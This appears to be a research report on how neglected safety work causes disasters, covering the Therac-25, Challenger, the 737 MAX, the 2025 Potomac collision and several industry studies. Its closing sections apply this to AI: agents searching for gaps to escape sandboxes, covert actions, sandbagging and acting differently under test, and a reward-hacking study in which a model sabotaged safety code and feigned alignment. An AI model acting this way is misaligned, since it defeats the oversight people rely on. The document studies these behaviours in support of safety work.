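AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983 but left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. A manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant hours of use. Even if the software had never failed in that time, the rule of three would only let us conclude that it failed less than about once in 900 hours.

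One of the remaining errors affected operators who typed quickly. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the setting to an electron beam within about eight seconds, part of the machine stayed set for X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does, because a metal filter absorbs most of it. In these accidents the filter was not in place, so the beam hit the patient directly.

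AECL had several warnings:

- In June 1985, a hospital physicist in Georgia asked whether the machine could produce an unspread electron beam, after a patient complained of a burn. AECL's engineers replied that it could not.
- In July, a patient in Ontario received an overdose. AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and said its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.
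- That autumn, a consultant and Canada's radiation regulator both called for an independent check on the position of the turntable that held the filter. AECL did not install one.
- In early 1986, a hospital in Washington state reported another burn. AECL wrote back that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

In March 1986, the typing error caused a fatal overdose in a patient in Texas. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later the same error caused a second fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the error.

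AECL dismissed the reports partly because it trusted its own analysis, and it had no proper system for following up on them. The hospitals did not know about each other's accidents.

The best evidence that the missing interlocks mattered comes from the Therac-20, which had the same software error as the Therac-25 but also had hardware interlocks. At a University of Chicago centre, new students often edited the settings in unusual ways and blew the machine's fuses. Nobody was hurt, because the hardware kept the beam off. The two machines differed in other ways, but they come close to a direct comparison of the same error with and without interlocks.

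The last overdose, in January 1987, had a different cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped its check of the turntable. A quality manager at AECL acknowledged that changes planned after the Texas accidents would have prevented this overdose, but the company had not yet installed them.

### The space shuttle *Challenger*

On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, with the second as a backup.

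The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly instead of closing as its designers had expected. This could leave the rings too loose to seal. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not think this would cause significant trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disagreed and recommended a redesign. Ray wrote two memos, which a branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

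On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). The design assumed that hot gas would never touch them. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but flights continued with the same design.

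In July 1985, after a primary seal failed in another of the booster's joints, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The booster manager at Marshall then waived it for each flight that followed.

The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters from sealing. Thiokol executives and managers at NASA's Marshall center rejected calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the center. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference where the engineers and managers discussed the warning.

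### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the shuttle in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. She called the process behind the decision the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a rule or design assumption, nothing bad happens, and they come to accept the departure as normal. They then judge the next departure against the new standard instead of the original one.

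NASA's original standard was that no hot gas should reach the O-rings. After the second flight, engineers and managers decided that a ring could lose some of its material and still seal. As later flights damaged the rings more, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Each increase was small, and they could justify it by pointing to the earlier flights that had returned safely.

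Those flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but at the 95% confidence level that record is consistent with a loss rate as high as 12% per flight. The damage also showed that the joint was not working as designed, so nobody could be sure how much safety margin remained.

The Presidential Commission described managers who knew, or should have known, about a hazard and failed to act. Vaughan argued instead that they had largely followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed that the joint was an acceptable risk. If Vaughan is right, looking for reckless managers or broken rules is a poor way to find neglect, because the rules may have shifted. Flying without fixing the joint still counts as neglect in the sense used here, because Marshall's engineers had identified the problem and proposed a redesign in 1977, and NASA could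 have grounded the shuttle while Thiokol carried it out.

Leveson and Turner report something similar among Therac-25 operators. At one clinic, the machine sometimes stopped about 40 times a day because of apparently low doses. Operators learned to press "P" for "proceed". One did so during the first Texas overdose, when the screen showed an error that the manual did not explain.

Relaxing a rule is not always a mistake, since some rules are stricter than necessary, but it matters whether anyone finds out why the departure did no harm. Engineers have a reason to permit more load if tests show that a part can take twice what is expected, but not if they know only that the last few flights landed, which may have been luck. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on how people respond to such lucky escapes.

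### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people, and in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and faulty assumptions about design and performance among the main factors congressional investigators identified.

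The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly, as happened on both flights.

Boeing assumed in its hazard assessment that if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. According to the same report, a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether a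 single sensor failure could set off MCAS, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

Boeing was under strong commercial pressure because Airbus was selling a rival plane and Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the training was required. Drawing attention to MCAS, a new flight-control system, could have led regulators to require it. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that investigators found Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots and that schedule pressure "was visible to all Boeing employees" on the program.

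The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, also had a warning. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the fault wasn't fixed. It reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

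The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, which is a reason for caution about how it assigns blame. The findings about the test pilot's response time and the dependence on one sensor come from Boeing's own records and the plane's design, so they don't depend on the committee's politics. It is harder to show how far commercial pressure caused the bad decisions, because nearly every aircraft program has deadlines and competitors.

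### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter on a night training flight collided with an airliner about to land at Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The most detailed account is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac that passed close to the approach to runway 33. Nobody had designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers relied on pilots to see each other, which is difficult at night against city lights. The helicopter crew said they could see the airliner, but they had probably not identified it. When the controller told them to pass behind it, one of the crew pressed the radio switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction.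 The helicopter was also above the route's 200-foot ceiling when the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group. Members said the group proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the runway's approach path. They recalled no formal answer, although one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. The group later asked the FAA to mark three collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts, including one where the 2025 collision happened. The FAA refused because the term applied to traffic on the ground. The FAA's rules also required a yearly review of the route charts, but it could not produce any record of one.

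The NTSB found plenty of evidence of danger in existing data. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on Route 4 and a neighbouring route came within 500 feet of an airliner 348 times. From January 2024 to January 2025, about half of the helicopters on the relevant part of Route 4 flew above the route's maximum altitude at some point.

No organisation combined all this information. The army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots had filed no reports of close encounters near the airport. The airline reviewed its pilots' collision warnings, but the warning system does not issue its most urgent instructions at very low altitude. FAA software flagged 874 encounters around the airport over three years, but staff classified none as a near collision because they mainly checked for rule violations.

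To keep up with heavy traffic, controllers had come to rely routinely on pilots to see each other. A manager described their approach as "making it work". The NTSB describes a "gradual normalization" of this practice, similar to what Vaughan found at NASA.

### Warnings that came to nothing

These investigations all began with a disaster. When a manager ignores an engineer's warning and nothing goes wrong, there is no inquiry. If most organisations ignore warnings all the time, finding that one was ignored before an accident is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to ignore them.

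Looking only at the bad cases can be misleading, as the O-ring records show. The Presidential Commission plotted the temperature of the joints for the seven flights on which the rings had suffered damage. The joints were at 63°F (17°C) or below on four flights and at 66°F (19°C) or above on three, which suggested no clear connection with cold. The connection appeared only when the commission added the flights without damage, which had seemed uninteresting. All four of the colder flights had damaged rings, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones.

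The same problem arises with ignored warnings. Suppose that investigators examine ten accidents and find that nine of the companies had ignored a warning, while one had acted on it. The table gives three invented histories that would all produce this finding:

| History | Projects that ignored a warning | Their accidents | Projects that acted on a warning | Their accidents | Risk after ignoring a warning |
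|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 9 (0.9%) | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | Nine times as high |
| B | 9,000 | 9 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | The same |
| C | 18,000 | 9 (0.05%) | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | Half as high |

The ten accident reports would be identical in each history. History C could happen if the companies that acted on warnings had more dangerous projects to begin with.

The relative risk comes from two ratios:

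relative risk = (accidents after ignored warnings ÷ accidents after heeded warnings) ÷ (projects that ignored warnings ÷ projects that heeded them)

Investigations can supply the first ratio, which is 9 in this example, but not the second. Researchers could estimate the second from a random sample of projects, most of which would never have had an accident. To estimate the probability of an accident, and not just the relative risk, they would also need the total number of projects. They would have to decide in advance what counts as a warning and compare projects with similar hazards.

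We cannot estimate even the first ratio from the four accidents in this section, because they are famous partly for their ignored warnings. Accident counts can also be far too low. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found US regulators knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals.

The Washington collision is unusual because the NTSB also counted harmless encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, 944,179 commercial flights arrived at or departed from the airport. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. Many of these were ordinary encounters in which the pilots could see each other. None ended in a collision, but an airliner and a helicopter collided there in January 2025.

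If we include the collision, the rate is about one per 15,000 close encounters. Because there was only one collision, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 2,700. This range is still too pessimistic, because it covers only the years just before the accident, although the helicopter routes had been on the chart since 1986. It also doesn't measure the effect of ignoring the controllers. That would require collision figures from similar airports that had moved their helicopter routes after a warning.

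### How clear the warnings were

Hindsight can also bias an investigation. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who were told how the events had ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know. An investigator who knows which joint failed can easily make the same mistake when reading an old memo about it.

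Warnings are also easy to miss when there are many other risks to watch. The booster joint was one of hundreds of shuttle parts whose failure could have destroyed the vehicle. In Washington, one standard measure gave little cause for alarm. Cockpit systems told pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7, which ranked the airport 114th of 257. The measure was misleading because the system does not give these instructions close to the ground. That was easy to see after the collision, but an analyst watching 257 airports beforehand might reasonably have looked elsewhere. Investigators of an AI incident face the same difficulty in judging missed alerts, such as those at OpenAI in 2026, unless they know how many false alarms came in around the same time.

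Documents written before an accident are the best protection against hindsight bias, because they show which warnings were clear before anyone knew the outcome. Ray's memos identified the joint, explained how it could fail and described the possible result more than six years before the accident. Canada's regulator asked AECL for an independent check on the turntable months before the Texas overdoses.

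The evidence about the 2013 proposal to move Route 4 is weaker, because the NTSB could not find any documents about it and relied on what members of the working group remembered after the crash. An FAA manager confirmed that the agency had received and rejected the later request to mark hotspots, so the evidence for that request is stronger.

### Whether the missing step would have helped

An investigation can establish how an accident happened and whether a particular step would have stopped it, even if no one knows how often such accidents occur. The evidence that a step would have stopped the accident varies in strength, and it is very strong for the Therac-25 because of the comparison with the Therac-20.

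The NTSB simulated the Washington collision with a newer warning system on the airliner, modified to give instructions down to 300 feet. This reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The modified system was not in use in 2025, so its absence was not neglect. But moving the helicopter route was feasible. The FAA closed the relevant part of Route 4 within weeks of the collision, and closing it earlier would have kept the helicopter off that path.

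Postponing the *Challenger* launch would have avoided the cold that worried the engineers, and redesigning the joint would have fixed the underlying fault. NASA later did redesign it, and no booster joint failed on the shuttle's remaining 110 flights. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree significantly. This check would have prevented a single bad reading from setting off the sequence in either crash.

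Some omissions are less clearly connected to the accident. The NTSB concluded only that yearly reviews of the helicopter charts would have provided "an opportunity" to notice the danger. A reviewer might have missed it, or noticed it and met the same resistance as the controllers. A step can also prevent one cause of an accident but not others. Correcting the typing error alone would not have prevented the last Therac-25 overdose, which came from the faulty counter. An independent hardware check could have stopped overdoses from either fault, because it did not depend on finding every mistake in the software.

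These cases show that some disasters would not happen without neglect, including disasters in which people cannot regain control of a machine in time. They are weaker evidence about whether the same safeguards would work against a misaligned AI agent, which might look for a way around them.

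## Trials and statistical studies from other industries

To measure how much skipping safety work raises the risk, researchers have to compare places that did more of it with similar places that did less. Ideally, they choose at random which places do the extra work, because then the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

### Random inspections

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect already tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries there also tend to fall afterwards whatever the inspector does, because a more ordinary year usually follows a very bad one.

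California's workplace safety regulator avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with an interval of 8% to 51%. Together, these estimates imply that the average cost per injury fell by about 18%, which would suggest that inspections were most effective at preventing serious injuries, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

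In congressional testimony with the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The team counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than company safety logs because inspectors often make companies keep more complete logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even when actual injuries don't.

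The main objection is that only the inspected group was chosen at random. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn names, so they picked the comparison firms themselves, matching by industry, region and size. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated the evidence as moderate for this reason. It also noted that inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit, but that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

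A later study of a federal program met this objection because a lottery assigned workplaces to the two groups. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, used the lottery to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, the sample had 13,251 workplaces, and those selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The p-value was 0.07, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

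The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the selected workplaces and did inspect about a quarter of those not selected within three years. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. In their online appendix, the estimated reduction from being selected is 3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 6.8%. Inspections probably do reduce injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

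Johnson and colleagues also studied workplaces whose injury rates were just high enough to put them on OSHA's target list. These workplaces were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below the cutoff, but the ones that were never inspected had no fewer injuries. This is only weak evidence that the threat of inspection does not reduce injuries, because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

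Inspectors don't fix hazards themselves, so if injuries fall after a visit, the most likely reason is that the company fixed things it could have fixed earlier. That makes these studies fairly direct evidence that neglect raises the injury rate. The 9% is the effect of one visit rather than of neglect as a whole, because inspectors miss hazards and the uninspected companies were also doing some safety work.

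### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff check the patient's identity and count the sponges to make sure none is left inside the patient. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients before and after. The good results led hospitals around the world to adopt it.

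When Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals, with very different results:

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
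| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death were 9% lower after the checklist was introduced, with a 95% interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. That result rules out anything like the halving of deaths at the eight hospitals, but it is consistent with a smaller benefit. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations.

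*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?* (2014) later summarised the Ontario team's work. There is evidence that the checklists were overpromised, and also that they were underdelivered.

Hospitals may have used the checklist less than they reported. Ontario hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, doubted such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, 2014). Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps at the eight hospitals in the original study, each of which had a full-time data collector. Even with the checklist in use, patients received all six steps only 56.7% of the time, up from 34.2%.

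Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall for the rest. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of patients. A team rushing to save someone's life may skip the form, and such a patient is more likely to die anyway.

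The original study may also have overpromised. It had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Results from four of the eight hospitals show how hard it is to tell what the checklist did:

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
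|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

The results at hospital 7 fit the simple explanation that complications fell because staff did more of the steps. But complications fell by a similar proportion at hospital 1, where staff had already been doing nearly all six steps. The new team briefings, which nobody measured, or the effect of being in a study might explain this. Hospital 5 improved the most, although its staff never completed all six steps for any patient. There, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier trials had shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent such infections, so this is the most convincing result in the study. It is evidence for that precaution,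 which staff had often been leaving out, more than for checklists.

A step that exists only on paper also distorts the statistics. Suppose a checklist prevents a share r of deaths when staff follow it, and they really follow it in a share q of operations. Researchers who compare hospitals with and without the checklist will then see deaths fall by

r × q

With r = 47%, the drop in deaths at the eight hospitals, and q = 18%, deaths would fall by about 8.5%, which matches the drop in Ontario. A much less effective checklist that everyone followed would produce the same drop. Ontario's records can't be used to tell which of these happened, because they show only whether a hospital said it had used the checklist, not what happened in the operating room. Researchers who rely on such records can easily make the mistake of concluding that a safety step is useless when hardly anyone has done it.

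### Deadlines

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs, under agreements with the companies that pay for part of the reviews. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months in 1997 and kept a 6-month limit for priority drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether these deadlines had led to more safety problems, using the approval times of all the new types of drug that the FDA reviewed from 1950 to 2004.

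Carpenter's team found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA disputed this and, according to Pink Sheet's trade press report *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, was preparing a rebuttal. Carpenter then put the raw data online with a 151-page memo, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted that the team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings, the strongest kind the FDA puts on a drug's label, but added that the FDA had missed many such warnings itself.

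Correcting the data raised the rate of safety problems among the 226 drugs approved at other times from 3% to 5%. Drugs approved close to a deadline still did worse. The correction involved only four or five drugs, so a few missing warnings changed the rate by more than half. Any estimate of how dangerous the deadlines were is therefore sensitive to small errors in the data.

Even with corrected data, the deadline may not explain the later safety problems. Reviewers can approve an obviously safe drug early, while a drug with worrying results takes longer and is more likely to reach the deadline. Such drugs might have had more safety problems later even if the FDA had taken another year to review them. The study is good evidence that approvals made just before a deadline deserve extra scrutiny, but weaker evidence that the deadline caused the harm.

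### Money

Companies in financial trouble have a reason to cut safety work. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that among 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. This link could have other explanations, such as bad management causing both low profits and accidents.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose when a firm's cash flow suddenly dropped or it had more debt, and fell when its cash flow suddenly increased. Firms with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so skimping on safety may cost even shareholders more than it saves, though a firm that cannot borrow may still have to skimp.

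Besides a shortage of money, firms can face pressure to meet profit forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms by how their profits measured up to stock market analysts' forecasts. Firms that just met or narrowly beat the forecast had more injuries and illnesses than firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017), a university press release, gives the difference as 10% to 15%.

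This pattern would make sense if managers who could just reach the target pushed their staff harder and cut optional spending, and Caskey and Ozel found signs of both. General prosperity explains it less well, because the safer firms were on both sides of the target. Caskey and Ozel could not randomly assign targets, so firms that reliably hit their forecasts may also differ from others in ways that affect safety.

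Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found something similar, according to BYU, Madsen's university. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal, and 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below it. This complicates Rose's finding, since it implies that an airline far below its profit goal can be safer than one close to it. The two studies cover different periods and mostly different airlines, so both could be right.

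Companies with plenty of money also face pressure to put production ahead of safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially. Each hour that a mine stopped for repairs or training now cost it more in lost revenue. Injuries fell when mines had extra cash that did not make production more valuable. A boom gives a company more money for safety but also makes slowing down more expensive, and in these mines the second effect was stronger.

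### Near misses

People at NASA normalised deviance, taking comfort from flights that had returned safely despite damage. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this reaction experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Participants, including NASA staff, rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or avoided failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one.

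In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data and also gave one of them a paragraph about earlier near misses. The people who read it felt that the risk was lower and were more willing to choose the riskier option.

People can reasonably feel slightly safer after a lucky escape. Suppose 10 of 50 past missions failed in a certain type of storm, a rate of 20%. If three more missions get through, the rate falls to 10 in 53, or 19%. That change should hardly affect anyone's decision. If the three missions came back damaged, they might even be evidence that the storms are more dangerous than the earlier rate suggested.

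Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became more complacent if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more cautious if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. According to *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, the complacent reaction is much more common in ordinary life, and most people see near misses as "false alarms" until something bad happens.

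These were choices in made-up scenarios, and both papers come from largely the same team. Still, the researchers controlled who read about the near misses, so the experiments show a cause, which the NASA records could not. When an AI agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails, the company's staff can likewise conclude either that the sandbox works or that the agent nearly got out.

### How much carries over to AI

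The claim that commercial pressure leads to loss of control has two parts: pressure makes companies do less safety work, and less safety work makes loss of control more likely. Evidence from other industries is more useful for the first part, because that part is about managers and engineers, who are much the same at an AI company as at a mine or an airline.

The leading AI companies have plenty of investors, so studies of firms short of cash may not describe them well. The mines are a better comparison, because demand for AI is very high and extra testing delays sales of a new model. If Anthropic or another AI company sells shares to the public, it will also have analysts' forecasts to meet. These studies make the race models' prediction that companies will cut safety work under competition more believable, though none of them covered an AI company.

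A company can record that it has audited a sandbox, just as a hospital can record that it has completed a checklist, but an outsider who sees only the record cannot tell whether anyone did the work properly.

The second part is harder to transfer because most of these studies counted frequent accidents with limited harm, such as falls and wound infections, and rare disasters can have quite different causes. BP had taken its low rate of worker injuries as a sign that its Texas City refinery was safe before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. An AI company could likewise prevent most accidental file deletions and still be unprepared for an agent that copies itself to outside servers.

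Workplace inspectors also check against rules developed over decades, and no comparable rules exist for frontier AI companies. An inspector at an AI company might miss more problems without such rules, or might find more to fix because so few people have looked before.

The biggest difference is that machinery does not search for gaps in its safeguards. Suppose a system can fail in 100 places, and some of these have no working safeguard. An ordinary fault strikes one place at random. A misaligned agent, or a human attacker using one, tries every gap and has a 50% chance of getting through each. With k gaps, the fault causes an accident k% of the time, and the agent gets out with probability 1 − 0.5^k:

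| Gaps | Random fault causes an accident | Searching agent gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 9% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Closing one gap out of ten prevents a tenth of the random accidents, about the reduction an OSHA inspection achieved, but barely lowers the agent's chance of success. Closing the last gap prevents only 1 random accident per 100 faults but cuts the agent's chance from 50% to zero. For a system that searches for gaps, the workplace studies may therefore overstate the value of a little extra care and understate the value of closing every gap.

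These numbers are invented, and they leave out monitoring. An agent that tries several gaps gives staff several chances to notice, if somebody reads the alerts. Many current agents also cause trouble without trying to escape, and the random column is a better guide to their mistakes.

Researchers could not repeat the OSHA trial with AI companies, because there are only a few frontier companies and the trial would require too many incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in incidents at the usual significance level, they would need about 1,500 incidents in the less careful group and 1,350 in the more careful group. To detect a 50% reduction, they would still need about 50 and 25, and a trial that required 75 losses of control would be too dangerous to run. But a single company could switch one safeguard on or off at random across thousands of isolated test runs and count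 how often the agent does something it should not.

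## Experiments that add or remove safety steps in AI models

Several teams have compared the same AI model with and without a particular safety step. Other factors are much closer to equal in these experiments than in comparisons of airlines or hospitals.

These experiments all measure behaviour that would probably precede loss of control, rather than loss of control itself. Examples include deceiving a supervisor, sabotaging code and breaking into a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists blackmail, attempted self-preservation and models' attempts to copy themselves elsewhere among the possible early warnings seen in controlled experiments.

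Medical researchers call this kind of measure a surrogate outcome, and it has misled them before. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died at a higher rate than patients on a placebo.

Surrogates for loss of control could mislead in a similar way. These experiments mostly measure the first factor in the three-factor breakdown, the chance that a model takes a dangerous action. If a safety step halves that chance and changes nothing else, it halves the risk. But if the step also teaches the model to hide what it does, so that the safeguards fail twice as often, the risk stays the same.

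### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a way to make models more open about what they do (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" reports an experiment in which researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason before acting about a short set of principles that forbade covert actions and strategic deception. In more than 180 test situations unlike those in the training, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

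The original models had already been through OpenAI's usual safety training, so the experiment measured the value of one extra step. Leaving that step out before 2025 was not neglect, because nobody had shown that it worked, but a company that leaves it out now has less of an excuse.

Some covert behaviour remained, and the researchers found more when they searched harder for it. The models also acted covertly less often when they reasoned about being tested, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary use. The remaining 0.4% is also hard to interpret because the tests were designed to elicit covert actions, which makes the rate higher than in everyday work, but the covert actions that survive training could be the ones a monitor is least likely to catch.

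### Leaving reward hacking uncorrected

The closest test of neglect comes from Anthropic. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what happens if a company knows that a model can cheat on its training tasks and trains it on them anyway. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers started with a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant.
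2. They taught it about some ways of cheating on coding tasks, either by training it on made-up documents or by describing the cheats in its instructions.
3. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were open to these cheats. Cheating earned the same reward as solving the problem, so the model learned to cheat.
4. They tested it on other tasks, where it had no training in doing anything harmful.

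The model's misbehaviour spread well beyond cheating. When the researchers asked it to help with code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned while having other goals. It also cooperated with malicious users. All of these behaviours increased at about the point in training when the model learned to cheat.

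This pattern, in which training a model in one narrow bad habit leads to much broader bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment. A likely explanation is that the model was trained on a lot of text in which people who cheat are also dishonest in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating makes it act more like that sort of character.

The researchers tried several corrections. Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

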